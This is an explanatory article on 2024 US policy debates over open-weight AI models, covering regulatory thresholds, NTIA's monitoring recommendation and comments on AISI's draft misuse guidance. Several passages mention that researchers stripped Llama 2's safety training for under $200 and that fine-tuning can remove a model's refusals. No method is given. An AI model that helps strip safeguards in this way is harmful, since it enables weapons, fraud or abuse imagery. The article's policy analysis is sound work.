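Any condition that applies only to some models needs a way to pick them out. Executive Order 14110 already used parameter counts and, in its reporting rule, 10^26 computing operations, and NTIA asked commenters whether computing power would remain useful. They proposed or discussed quite different measures:

| Measure | Who supported it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of 10^26 operations | MIRI, for the time being | Deciding which developers should share safety information |
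| Development cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more | OpenAI | Deciding which models need an assessment for catastrophic risk |
| A significant advance on current models | Partnership on AI | Deciding which models should start with restricted access |
| Specified dangerous capabilities | Microsoft | Triggering a license or export restriction |

The Future Society, a nonprofit working on AI governance, also wanted the government to set risk categories and thresholds, with measures that depend on evaluation results, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*.

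A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. The main problem with using compute as a threshold is that training becomes more efficient. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations two years later with an eighth as many, about 1.25 × 10^25. A threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss the new model. MIRI therefore wanted a regulator that could lower the threshold quickly and base it on forecasts, and warned that a sudden breakthrough could make even this approach fail. It never endorsed 10^26 as the point at which release becomes unsafe.

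OpenAI chose a cost threshold partly to spare small developers the expense of an assessment. Testing is a small part of the budget for a model costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but it could be a substantial part for a small developer and might discourage the project. The competitive open model that Databricks reportedly trained for $10 million would have been exempt. OpenAI thought that cheaper models were much less likely to pose catastrophic risks, even allowing for better fine-tuning. But MIRI's estimate creates a problem for this threshold too, because it implies that a training run costing $200 million today would cost about $25 million in two years for the same performance, if hardware prices stay the same. The exemption would then cover a model that OpenAI had earlier thought worth assessing.

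The Partnership on AI's threshold moves in the opposite direction because it defined a frontier model by comparison with the current state of the art. It considered whether a model has significantly more advanced capabilities, greatly exceeds current standards in parameters or compute, shows signs of new self-learning abilities, or can act directly in the real world. As other developers catch up, the same model stops counting as frontier. This makes sense if the main worry is the unexpected behavior of a new kind of model, since people learn about it over time, but less sense for a known danger. A model that can help someone build a weapon doesn't become safer because ten others can do it too, although releasing another may add little risk.

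Microsoft gave another reason not to rely on parameter counts: small language models such as its own Phi-2 could outperform significantly larger ones.

Tested capabilities are the most direct measure of danger, and MIRI said it would prefer a principled capability threshold to one based on compute. But developers can test a model only after at least partly training it, and a capability threshold is only as good as the test. So it makes sense to use compute or cost to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens next. OpenAI's proposal worked this way, with cost determining who should do an assessment and the level of risk determining whether mitigations are needed.

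### Who gains from limits on open models

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told NTIA to be wary of general claims about the risks of open models, especially claims from AI companies that want to protect themselves from competition. The Open Source Initiative, which summarized the comment, had also written to NTIA in favor of openness.

The suspicion is understandable, because a rival that gives away comparable weights makes it harder for OpenAI to charge for its models. A company with a large budget can also afford testing more easily than a small one. OpenAI's cost threshold would exempt small competitors but could still cover Meta, the open developer best able to pay for a model that competes with OpenAI's. Even a neutral rule about mitigations would burden Meta more than OpenAI.

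But OpenAI asked for much less than one would expect if it were trying to shut out open rivals. It accepted the same assessments for its own models, warned against discouraging smaller developers, and did not request a ban or a license. MIRI, which had no commercial model to protect, wanted stricter limits. The Future Society also wanted thresholds but worried that overly restrictive policies would concentrate the market, so concern about competition doesn't settle whether to have limits.

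The critics also had something to gain. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that can build on free weights, and Meta hoped that developers around the world would adopt its models. Even the Partnership on AI has corporate funding, as Microsoft disclosed when it recommended the group's guidance to NTIA. Ignoring everyone with an interest in the outcome would mean discarding much of the comment record.

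OpenAI's business interest hardly matters for its claim that published files can't be recalled, because anyone can check that. It matters more for OpenAI's account of how well it polices its own service, which readers have to take on trust because outsiders can't see how many hackers it missed.

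## Why NTIA recommended monitoring over restriction

Commenters who opposed limits wanted evidence that open models add risk, while those who favored limits warned that such evidence might come too late. NTIA saw merit in both arguments. In its report of 30 July 2024, it concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict publication for the time being, but to monitor for specific dangers and prepare to act on them.

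### Three conditions for a marginal risk

Meta and several other commenters had compared the risks of open models with those of closed models and existing technology. NTIA added a comparison with the open models that people can already download. It counted a risk as marginal only if it met all three of these conditions:

1. The risk is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind.
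2. It is greater than with other technology, such as search engines, and greater than with AI models outside the executive order's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already published.

NTIA applied the same conditions to benefits. Publishing a model that can provide instructions for making a toxin adds no marginal risk if another downloadable model provides them equally well, because blocking the new model would leave the old one available. NTIA thought this comparison with existing models mattered most for policies that restrict release. Limits on publication can't reduce the harm from a model that is already public, though stricter control of laboratory supplies could.

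The conditions are hard to apply because researchers mostly study models that are already public. Their results provide a baseline but don't show how much the next model will add, so someone has to predict what that model will be able to do.

Another problem is that the comparison with smaller models, taken literally, excludes any harm that small models cause just as well as large ones, however severe. The clearest harm NTIA found, sexual abuse imagery, comes from small models.

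### Public safety, geopolitics, society and competition

NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave users more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did. The only note on that sentence names a possible exception, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. The agency thought later models might be more dangerous, especially if developers trained them on confidential or carefully selected weapons data, or greatly improved their multi-step reasoning. Even then, a person with a design would need the skill and equipment to make the weapon.

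Biological design tools worried NTIA for a separate reason. They can create new information, while language models mostly pass on existing information. Other people can also add a dangerous ability that the developer left out of an open model. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that, less than a month after the release of Evo, a model of DNA, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans.

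The evidence on cyberattacks was mixed. NTIA cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and a report that criminals may have used Llama 2 to help steal employees' login details. But many attack tools were already free online, and hackers whose methods work may not change them. The agency thought help with phishing and other ways of deceiving people might be the most significant extra risk in the near term. Defenders had also built tools on open models, such as the threat detector Security-BERT, and could use them without sending sensitive data to an outside company.

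Open US models also carried both a geopolitical risk and a benefit. In mid-2024, NTIA considered many of them more advanced than most closed models from other countries. A rival state could therefore use them to save the expense of training its own, learn from their design, and escape some of the effect of US chip export controls, which aim to limit its computing power. But the same models could attract allies and developing countries that might otherwise build on a rival's technology. The agency did not know how much US models added to rivals' military research. Losing the American lead would reduce both the risk and the benefit.

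NTIA reached a firm conclusion about one societal harm, finding that open models had increased the marginal risk of child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery compared with both closed models and older technology. A company that runs a closed model can more easily block requests for such images. Making a realistic fake took considerable skill and time before generative AI, but now a person needs only a set of pictures of the victim to fine-tune an open model.

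One model behind this problem, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, has 860 million parameters, far fewer than the order's definition requires. NTIA acknowledged that it was extrapolating from small models to the larger ones it had to assess. That is a sensible way to anticipate harm, but it fits poorly with the agency's own test, which excludes risks that smaller models pose equally. The best-supported finding of harm therefore gives little support to a limit on large models, since a ban on publishing the weights of models with more than 10 billion parameters would not have covered Stable Diffusion 1.5.

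NTIA was less sure about other social harms. It noted that a proprietary voice-cloning model produced the January 2024 robocall that imitated President Biden and discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. Because closed models could already produce convincing fakes, NTIA thought current large open models might not make political deepfakes much worse. Researchers disagreed about disinformation, since some thought false stories were harder to spread than to write. Access to the weights lets users fine-tune away a model's protections against discriminatory bias, but it also helps outside researchers test for that bias more thoroughly.

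On competition, NTIA expected open weights to help mainly the firms that build products on leading models, rather than the firms that train them. The government's planned National AI Research Resource would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, whereas Meta alone expected to spend over $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. NTIA worried that a wide choice of open models could make the market look more competitive than it was, while a few companies still controlled most of the computing power and expert staff.

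### Why the agency could not strike a balance

NTIA refused to say whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed the benefits, either overall or within most of these areas. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Models change too fast for anyone to predict their abilities reliably from current ones.
2. Even a perfect prediction of ability would not give the size of the risks and benefits, which also depend on who uses a model and for what.
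3. Openness lets more people find new uses, so it tends to increase both.
4. So nobody could yet say which was larger.

The second step matters most because it implies that better laboratory tests would not be enough. NTIA used deepfakes as its example. A foreign agent who uses a deepfake to disrupt an election is a problem, but the problem grows when high school students everywhere can make fake videos of their classmates. The technology could be the same in both cases, but far more people have it in the second.

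The agency also asked how to weigh gains in safety research or cyber defense against the spread of abuse imagery, but did not answer. More evidence can show how many fake images a model produces or how many security flaws it helps repair, but not how many repaired flaws would make up for one victim. NTIA presented its uncertainty mainly as a shortage of evidence, but part of it was a question of values that monitoring would not settle.

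### Three options and the middle one

NTIA considered three broad policies and listed arguments for and against each:

| Policy | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the weights | Malicious people find models harder to adapt; biological weapons may become harder to make; rival states get less help | Less transparency and safety research; investment may move abroad; badly drawn rules miss real harms; little effect if other countries publish; possible free-speech challenges |
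| Monitor, and build the capacity to respond | Time to hire and learn; more precise action later; the public keeps the benefits of open weights | Expense for the government; burdens on companies, especially small ones; danger of exposing trade secrets; waste if done badly |
| Accept or promote openness | Lightest regulatory burden; more innovation and academic research; easier access for small businesses | Government understands new risks less well and prepares less for them; subsidies could make the risks worse; possible later bills, for example for cyber defense |

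"Restrict" ranged from an outright ban to export controls, licenses and compulsory staged release. "Accept or promote" covered both leaving the market alone and paying developers to publish, which requires much more government action.

NTIA chose monitoring for two main reasons besides the lack of evidence. First, banning the release of some or all large models would make evidence harder to collect, because researchers, companies and regulators learn a lot from published models. Second, monitoring would preserve the government's option to restrict certain future models.

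Faced with the same uncertainty, MIRI had wanted developers to hold back because nobody can retract a release, whereas NTIA wanted releases to continue, partly because people learn from them. NTIA's point about keeping options open is only partly true, because the government can still restrict the next model if it waits but permanently loses the chance to restrict each model released in the meantime. NTIA accepted this, writing that restrictions work best before a capability appears in any open-weight model. Its recommendation therefore depends heavily on early warning.

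The case against restriction is also stronger for a broad ban than for a narrow license. Microsoft had been willing to accept a license for models with certain weapons-related capabilities, and that license would have left nearly all research and most start-ups unaffected. NTIA conceded that targeted restrictions may do less harm than broad ones, but it listed the harms of all restrictions together and did not weigh a narrow license separately.

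NTIA also borrowed from the policy at the other end of its range of options. It wanted the government to monitor risks while supporting openness, possibly with subsidies, and considered the National AI Research Resource a promising way to provide that support.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter describes monitoring as a cycle that starts with gathering evidence, particularly about closed models. The best closed models were usually ahead of open ones, so their abilities gave some indication of what open models would later be able to do. NTIA wanted the government to test models, support outside researchers who did so, and study how people used models after release. It also wanted criteria for deciding which models should be tested before developers published the weights, with the results made public as far as possible.

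For each risk, officials would keep a file containing:

- one or more indicators, which might be technical (can an AI agent manipulate its surroundings?) or social (how many people use a system, or how easily can they buy a dangerous material?)
- a threshold for each indicator
- a set of possible responses

Officials would then compare the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the policymaking runway, the lag between closed and open models, because it determines how quickly they need to decide. NTIA wanted lawyers and social scientists involved as well as technical staff, since test scores are weak evidence of how people will use a model.

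If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government would consider restricting access to a class of models or intervening elsewhere without restricting the weights. NTIA's suggestions for the latter included better email filters against phishing, controls on dangerous materials, limits on access to weapons-related datasets, and help for victims. GitHub and CDT had argued for this kind of downstream action, and the agency agreed that it would often be the most effective way to reduce risk.

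In one passage, NTIA wrote that the marginal risks should "substantially outweigh" the marginal benefit before the government intervened. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models* called this a "relatively high standard". But an earlier passage kept open the option to restrict some models if their risks "sufficiently" outweighed the benefits, which could mean much less, so officials who wanted to restrict a model and developers who wanted to publish it could both quote NTIA.

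### The example grid

In an appendix, NTIA worked through one risk, that AI helps more people in the United States make and use a weapon. NTIA gave two indicators for it: how much education a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and how easily they could get the materials. Evaluators could start by red-teaming leading open and closed models, with subject experts judging how much the models helped.

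The agency put the two indicators on the axes of a grid and listed possible responses in each cell. In the version below, "models" means restricting both the open weights of certain classes of model and access to closed ones. "Materials" means restricting specific materials, and "fine-tuning" means security controls on services that let customers fine-tune closed models with sensitive data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Hobbyist or bachelor's degree | Master's degree | Doctorate |
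|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Materials or fine-tuning |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Materials |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models, materials or fine-tuning | Models or materials | Do nothing |
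| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | Models | Models | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Suppose the evaluators find that a chatbot enables someone with a relevant master's degree to make a weapon, using materials that specialty suppliers sell without legal restrictions. The entry for this case, in the table's second row, is "models or materials", so the agency in charge should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If the model instead enables only people with doctorates, and suppliers have to track who buys the materials, the entry is "do nothing". NTIA did not explain each entry, but the reason is presumably that few people have that much expertise and the purchase records already offer some protection.

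The grid also shows how one response can make another unnecessary, at least for a while. In the master's degree example, the government could regulate the materials heavily instead of restricting the model. That moves the case to the bottom row, where no further action is needed. But if a later model enables hobbyists to make the same weapon, the case moves at least one column to the left. The only response in that cell is to restrict models, because the government has already used its controls on materials.

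NTIA meant the grid to illustrate a method. It wrote that the template did not suggest specific thresholds or responses, and that subject experts should maintain the real versions. Even the agency responsible for a risk could reject the options in a cell. The grid is therefore not evidence that NTIA wanted to restrict models as soon as they could help a hobbyist.

The grid also leaves out how many people want to make such a weapon and what benefits the model has, although NTIA said elsewhere that officials should consider benefits when they set thresholds. It does not distinguish open models from closed ones, or new models from old ones, as the test for marginal risk requires. An official who used only the grid might restrict a new model when an equally helpful one was already on thousands of computers.

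### Why size is a poor boundary

Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. A rule covering only models with at least 10 billion parameters would therefore have applied to the weaker model but not the stronger one.

NTIA took this comparison from a developer's blog post, and benchmarks of general ability don't measure danger. But the comparison shows well enough that a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one, which is all it has to show.

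Lowering the parameter floor would not help for long. A floor of 5 billion parameters would cover Llama 3 8B and Evo, which has about 7 billion, but it would miss Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the biological design tools that have only hundreds of millions. A floor low enough to include those would also cover many harmless models, and better training methods would keep making small models more capable.

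In an endnote, NTIA explained why cheaper training might justify either a narrower or a broader definition. It cited a rule of thumb from the former head of the AI company Mosaic that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million today would cost about $6 million in two years. If very many people can afford to train such models, a rule that covers all of them may be impossible to enforce, so a narrower definition might be better. The argument for a broader definition is that models of the same size will also become more capable, and so more dangerous.

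The agency still thought numbers such as training compute could serve as a first filter for deciding which models to examine. Beyond that, NTIA listed ten factors. Five describe how a developer builds a model: the number of parameters, the training compute, the training data, the architecture and training methods, and the types of information the model can process, such as text, images or genetic data. Officials can learn about another three mainly from tests: the range of tasks the model can do, its performance on particular tasks, and whether it can do things nobody trained it for. The last two are the harmful uses people have identified and the number of people and systems that use the model or are affected by it.

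NTIA did not rank these factors or say how to combine them, because their importance depends on the situation. Under such a list, a developer can't escape scrutiny just by making a model slightly smaller. But the list also doesn't let developers work out in advance whether a future rule will cover a planned model, which they could do with a single numerical threshold and which is that approach's main attraction.

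### What the headlines left out

NTIA advised the government not to forbid the publication of model weights and left the decision to publish to developers. Its own publicity emphasized openness. NTIA (2024) headed its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", though it mentioned possible restrictions further down. Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) presented the recommendation as continued access for everyone. Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) overstated the recommendation, reporting that NTIA had found that the weights of general-purpose models should be public.

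The Associated Press was more careful and included the time limit in its headline, *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024). NTIA had kept even severe measures available for future models. The most severe would stop a developer from offering a model to the public at all, including through its own website. Others would forbid only the sharing of weights, or require hosting platforms to keep certain weights off their sites. NTIA added that such measures would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence of risk.

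NTIA's recommendation on audits received less attention. It wanted the government to encourage audits of AI models and, where appropriate and where the law allowed, to require them. The recommendation was aimed mainly at closed models, especially those more capable than any advanced open model, because they could give early warning of what open models might later do. Although the inquiry was about open weights, its proposal could therefore have imposed compulsory audits on companies such as OpenAI, which had supported a voluntary approach. Even the fact sheet that NTIA (2024) issued with the report listed research, indicators and thresholds but left out compulsory audits.

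NTIA admitted that the United States lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks from open-weight models or respond to them effectively. A significant part of its recommendation was to build that capacity, which would take money, staff and cooperation from other agencies. NTIA could only advise the President to provide them. Without them, its policy would in practice look much like the hands-off policy it had rejected.

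### Reactions in 2024

Groups that had opposed restrictions welcomed NTIA's report. Kevin Bankston of CDT said NTIA had "correctly concluded" that there was not yet enough evidence of novel risks to justify new limits, as MeriTalk reported. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge called the report a "careful assessment". Prem Trivedi, in Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), praised the focus on marginal risk and the call to collect evidence. Venzke, an ACLU lawyer, also viewed the report favorably in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach* (2024).

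Industry supporters of open models liked the report too. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open models, welcomed the report's agreement with a recent Federal Trade Commission statement that open weights could reduce costs and increase choice. IBM's research director, Darío Gil, told Nextgov that the report should encourage investment in open-source AI.

Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024) was supportive. It quoted the passage in which NTIA declined to rule out future restrictions, and welcomed the plans for research and government expertise. It also repeated the joint letter's request to involve a wider range of federal agencies, and asked for more money to develop and maintain open-source AI.

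Davidson told O'Brien that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report took "a more balanced view" of the benefits. Open AI models were also becoming an election issue. Senator JD Vance, then Donald Trump's running mate, had already supported them and warned that large technology companies wanted regulations that would protect their position.

Commenters who wanted limits got part of what they asked for. The Center for AI Policy had made two main recommendations. NTIA adopted something close to the first, better monitoring and forecasting of highly capable AI, but put off the second, keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security came closer to getting what it wanted. It had not asked for export controls on models in 2024, but it wanted the government to prepare them in case models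 with dangerous biological abilities appeared.

NTIA placed the burden of proof on the government, not on developers as MIRI had proposed. Under its plan, developers could publish model weights unless the government had shown that the risks were great enough to justify a restriction.

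## NIST's first draft on misuse and the comments on it

Four days before NTIA released its report advising the government to let developers publish model weights, the U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI) issued draft advice on how a developer should decide whether to release a model at all. The draft recommended the same practices for open and closed models. Supporters of open models complained that open developers could not follow some of them, while groups more worried about catastrophes mostly wanted AISI to ask for more.

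### Whom AISI addressed

AISI wrote the draft mainly for the "initial developer" of a dual-use foundation model, the organization that trains it. It reasoned that initial developers have the most influence over what a model can do, how people get access to it and what safeguards it has. A cloud company that runs the model for the developer shares some of that influence, so AISI gave it some of the responsibility. AISI acknowledged that other businesses, outside evaluators and government agencies also play important roles, but did not write the practices for them.

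AISI used "misuse" to mean deliberate harm, such as making weapons, attacking computer systems or generating sexual abuse imagery. It took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Executive Order 14110, including the minimum size, so it had the same problem as NTIA with abuse imagery. AISI conceded in a note that people can also misuse many smaller models, including some image generators, but the draft did not cover these.

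AISI also left out bias and accidents. EPIC, a privacy group, objected that attackers can exploit a model's biases, so a developer can't manage misuse well while ignoring bias. MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) and the Center for AI Policy accepted the narrow scope but asked for later guidance on misalignment, the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions.

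### Seven objectives and 21 practices

AISI divided its advice into seven objectives and suggested two to five practices for each. Under every practice, it listed documents developers could share to show what they had done. Developers could use a different practice if they explained why it worked at least as well.

| Objective | A typical practice |
|---|---|
| 1. Anticipate misuse | List the main threats, naming for each an attacker, a harmful task and the ability the attacker would need from the model |
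| 2. Plan how to manage the risk | Decide what level of risk would be unacceptable for each threat |
| 3. Manage the risk of theft | Keep security strong enough to stop outsiders and employees from stealing the weights |
| 4. Measure the risk | Have independent experts try to get past the safeguards |
| 5. Manage the risk before deployment | Release the model only if the remaining risk is acceptable |
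| 6. Respond to misuse after deployment | Monitor the services through which people use the model |
| 7. Be open about the risk | Publish regular reports on tests and safeguards |

AISI wanted developers to predict a model's dangerous abilities before building it, based on those of similar models, and to adjust or halt development if they couldn't protect a dangerous model from theft. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked AISI to reorganize the objectives to follow a model's life from start to finish.

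The fifth objective matters most for open weights, and AISI split it into three practices. The developer first works out what access an attacker would gain from each possible deployment. AISI noted that sharing weights can greatly limit a developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. The developer then adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, and gathers reliable evidence that they work before depending on them. Finally, it decides whether to proceed with, modify, delay or cancel the deployment. Because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release, AISI suggested leaving a margin of safety, with a larger margin for severe or poorly understood risks.

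AISI left developers to decide how much risk to accept. It asked them to deploy a model only when they had "adequately managed" the risk, which meant at least keeping it within their own tolerance. A reckless company could therefore set a high tolerance, follow every practice in the draft and still publish a dangerous model.

Commenters on both sides noticed this gap. In its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document*, the Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy group, criticized the lack of clear criteria, especially for deciding when to stop developing a model. It wanted developers to write down how they would recognize an unmanageable risk, considering the harm's severity and likelihood and whether they could reduce it. It also wanted AISI to use the phrase "adjust or halt" consistently, since AISI had told developers in one passage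 only to plan to "adjust" their strategy.

The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group with nearly 400 member companies, had the opposite worry. Its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024) predicted that people would expect developers to reduce the risk of harm to zero. AISI had told developers to weigh benefits when setting their limits, not to eliminate all risk. But it gave no example of an acceptable risk, so a company's lawyers might assume the strictest reading.

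### An open-weight developer tries to follow the draft

Suppose a small company plans to train a language model with 70 billion parameters and publish its weights. Before training, it considers the threat that someone with a biology degree uses the model to make a toxin. It asks how much more the model would help this person than a search engine or the models already online, how many people might try, and whether controls on materials would stop them anyway. It estimates the new model's abilities from tests of similar models. It then decides that it won't publish if the model would let such people complete much more of the work than they could without it. The company can do all of this whether or not it plans to publish.

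AISI's draft recommended preventing the theft of model weights only where this was necessary to manage the risk of misuse. The AI Alliance told AISI that open models carry little or no risk of theft, and asked it to make clear that secrecy matters only for proprietary ones. Ball (2024), a research fellow at the Mercatus Center giving his own views, went further in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1*. He thought the objective on theft implied that publishing weights was itself a failure. Even a company that intends to release its weights needs some security until it has finished testing. If someone steals and distributes the weights before the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the company can no longer choose to keep them private.

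Next, the company hires independent experts and gives them the weights, because future attackers will have the weights too. If the experts fine-tune the model and it stops refusing dangerous requests, the company has to judge the risk as if the refusals did not exist. If the risk is still below its limit, it can publish the weights. Otherwise, it might retrain the model without the most dangerous data, offer it only through its own website, or cancel the release.

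A company that has published its model's weights might later learn from a newspaper that a criminal has been using the model. It would have no record of what the criminal typed and couldn't cut off access. AISI foresaw this problem. For models with widely available weights, it recommended that developers consider other ways to look for patterns of malicious behavior, and that they plan how known misuse will affect their later decisions. AISI didn't name any of these other ways, though it separately advised developers to ask third-party distributors to watch for misuse and share what they find.

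| Practices | Can the company follow them? |
|---|---|
| Anticipating misuse and setting limits (1.1 to 2.2) | Yes |
| Preventing theft (3.1 to 3.3) | Yes, until it publishes |
| Measuring abilities and red-teaming (4.1 and 4.2) | Yes, if the testers can alter the weights |
| Assessing a deployment and deciding on it (5.1 and 5.3) | Yes, but it can't reverse the decision to publish |
| Adding safeguards (5.2) | Partly: it can change the training, but users can leave out any separate filter |
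| Monitoring use (6.1) | Only on its own service or with the help of other companies that host the model |
| Responding to misuse (6.2) | Partly: it can't withdraw the weights, but it can change later models |
| Protecting employees and researchers who report problems; paying for reports (6.3 to 6.5) | Yes |
| Publishing reports and disclosing practices and incidents (7.1 to 7.3) | Yes, for the incidents it hears about |

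Only three of the draft's 21 practices (safeguards, monitoring and response) depend much on control after release, so the draft was more usable for open developers than its critics suggested. But a closed developer can use those three practices when its tests miss something, which means an open developer has to rely more heavily on the tests.

Ball was harsher. Of the 14 example safeguards in an appendix, he judged nine "fully incompatible" with open-source AI and thought another advised against open release, which left four that any developer could use before deployment. His count is a little unfair because, by elimination, one of the nine is to start with a limited audience and gradually widen access, as OpenAI did before it published GPT-2 in full. But blocking users and returning to an earlier version do require control of the model.

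Ball wanted specific advice on emerging methods that make safeguards harder to remove by fine-tuning. AISI had mentioned such methods in one line of the appendix, without explaining how to use them. Among other measures, the AI Alliance suggested giving users a way to report harmful outputs, paying people who find security flaws, and supplying safety tools to businesses that adapt the model. It added that developers might have to search news reports and social media to learn about incidents.

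### The dispute over marginal risk

TechFreedom, a technology-policy think tank, made a more serious accusation. In its comment of September 2024, Andy Jung argued that NTIA and NIST had taken "irreconcilable positions" on open models despite belonging to the same department. His argument was roughly as follows:

1. NTIA judged open models by the risks and benefits they add compared with closed models and other technology.
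2. AISI told developers to manage the risks of a release without weighing the benefits of openness.
3. Some of these risks, such as users fine-tuning the model, are inherent in open weights.
4. So a developer who follows AISI's advice will face pressure to keep its model closed.

The second step is wrong. Jung wrote that AISI mentioned weighing benefits only in a note on the last page, but AISI had also told developers to weigh them when setting their risk limits, and to revise the limits if the expected benefits grew. It also told them to compare how much the model would help an attacker with the help available from other models and digital tools. Developers are supposed to use these limits when deciding on a release, so the benefits of openness do affect the decision.

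The AI Alliance made a similar complaint, and the Federation of American Scientists wrote that AISI had not mentioned measuring marginal risk. These groups overlooked AISI's discussion of alternatives and benefits, probably because it was in the wrong place. AISI included it under its first two objectives but did not repeat it in its advice on deployment, where an open developer would be most likely to look.

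The two agencies' positions are also compatible. NTIA was considering when the government should forbid publication, while AISI was advising developers on what to do voluntarily. As with the Partnership on AI's advice to NTIA, one can consistently ask for more evidence before the government bans a release than before a company decides to delay one.

Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute’s Draft Document* (2024) supported the draft overall but asked AISI to add that its practices should not discourage open release when there is no evidence of marginal risk. That addition would have made the draft clearer and met much of Jung's concern without a separate document.

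*Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), from researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, asked that decisions to release a model focus on marginal risk. They noted that an attacker can sometimes get more out of an existing model by giving it more computing power or building special software around it. If an older model with this kind of help is as dangerous as the new one, delaying the new one does little good. They suggested that in such cases developers consider helping potential victims defend themselves instead of holding back the model.

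The Federation also wanted AISI to distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk, meaning the total risk a model poses. Both are worth measuring. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, and every developer compares its model only with the most recent one online, no single release will look important, but the total danger may have grown a lot after ten of them.

### Separate treatment, but stricter or looser?

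TechFreedom wanted separate guidance for open and closed models or, failing that, a revised draft specifying which practices apply to each. The Center for Data Innovation, in Omaar's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, likewise asked AISI to tailor its advice to the challenges and opportunities of each type of model. It also wanted AISI to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on how people use a system.

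Writing in their own names, five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, agreed that AISI should treat open developers differently, but wanted it to ask them to take additional precautions (Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). They recognized that open models help outside researchers and spread control more widely, and wanted AISI to adapt some practices accordingly. They also wanted open developers to consider alternatives to publication, assess highly capable models more thoroughly, and not publish any model more capable than all existing ones.

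If every developer followed this last recommendation, no open model could be the best in the world when it came out. That would have made little difference in 2024, because the best closed models were usually ahead. But a model's rank is a poor measure of its danger. A new model might be the best at mathematics without helping anyone make a weapon. The rule would also allow a developer to publish the second-best model, even if the best one is closed and its developer blocks dangerous requests. Publication could then give attackers their first unguarded access to a dangerous ability.

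Schuett and colleagues wanted AISI to ask less of developers whose models were less capable. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, and thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. They therefore wanted the most demanding practices to apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the executive order's reporting rule. Other developers could follow a simpler version of the practices. This would have reduced the burden on many small open developers, whom the AI Alliance also wanted to protect.

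### Weak tests and what to do about them

Almost everyone agreed that developers could not measure misuse risk well. AISI began its draft with seven reasons for this. For example, a model's score on one task may be a poor guide to its performance on a related task, and real attackers may have more time or expertise than testers. Even an accurate score for knowledge doesn't show how much harm will follow, because an attacker may also need equipment or materials. SIIA described methods in this field as being in their "infancy", as did Schuett and colleagues.

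Commenters gave AISI several examples of the problem. Stanford HAI cited an index in which only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. It also cited a study in which changing a prompt's format altered a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Schuett and colleagues pointed out that a model may do well on a test of weapons-related knowledge because it has memorized the answers. The Federation noted that OpenAI had found it difficult to derive a meaningful threshold from the results of its study of biological threats.

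SIIA wanted AISI to provide technical guidance for each practice or, where none existed, to label the practice "aspirational" and indicate when guidance might follow. AISI already described its objectives as aspirational, but not the practices. The AI Alliance thought AISI should recommend research into better methods before expecting developers to use them.

Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to act on the evidence that was available, but to use it differently. They distinguished two kinds of limit:

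- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. A developer might refuse to release a model that has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a deadly attack.
- A capability threshold is a limit on what the model can do unless the developer has adequate protections in place. The developer might refuse to release an unprotected model that enables a biology graduate to complete a particular dangerous procedure.

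Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, and to use risk estimates mostly to set those thresholds, because testers can watch graduates attempt a procedure, or a safe substitute for it, but nobody can directly observe a 1 in 10,000 chance. They also wanted developers of the largest models to write a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, as nuclear power and aviation companies already do.

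Stanford HAI wanted developers to publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests, including the prompts and settings. Developers who couldn't publish everything could release part of the code. It also wanted developers to treat a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may find better ways to draw out its abilities.

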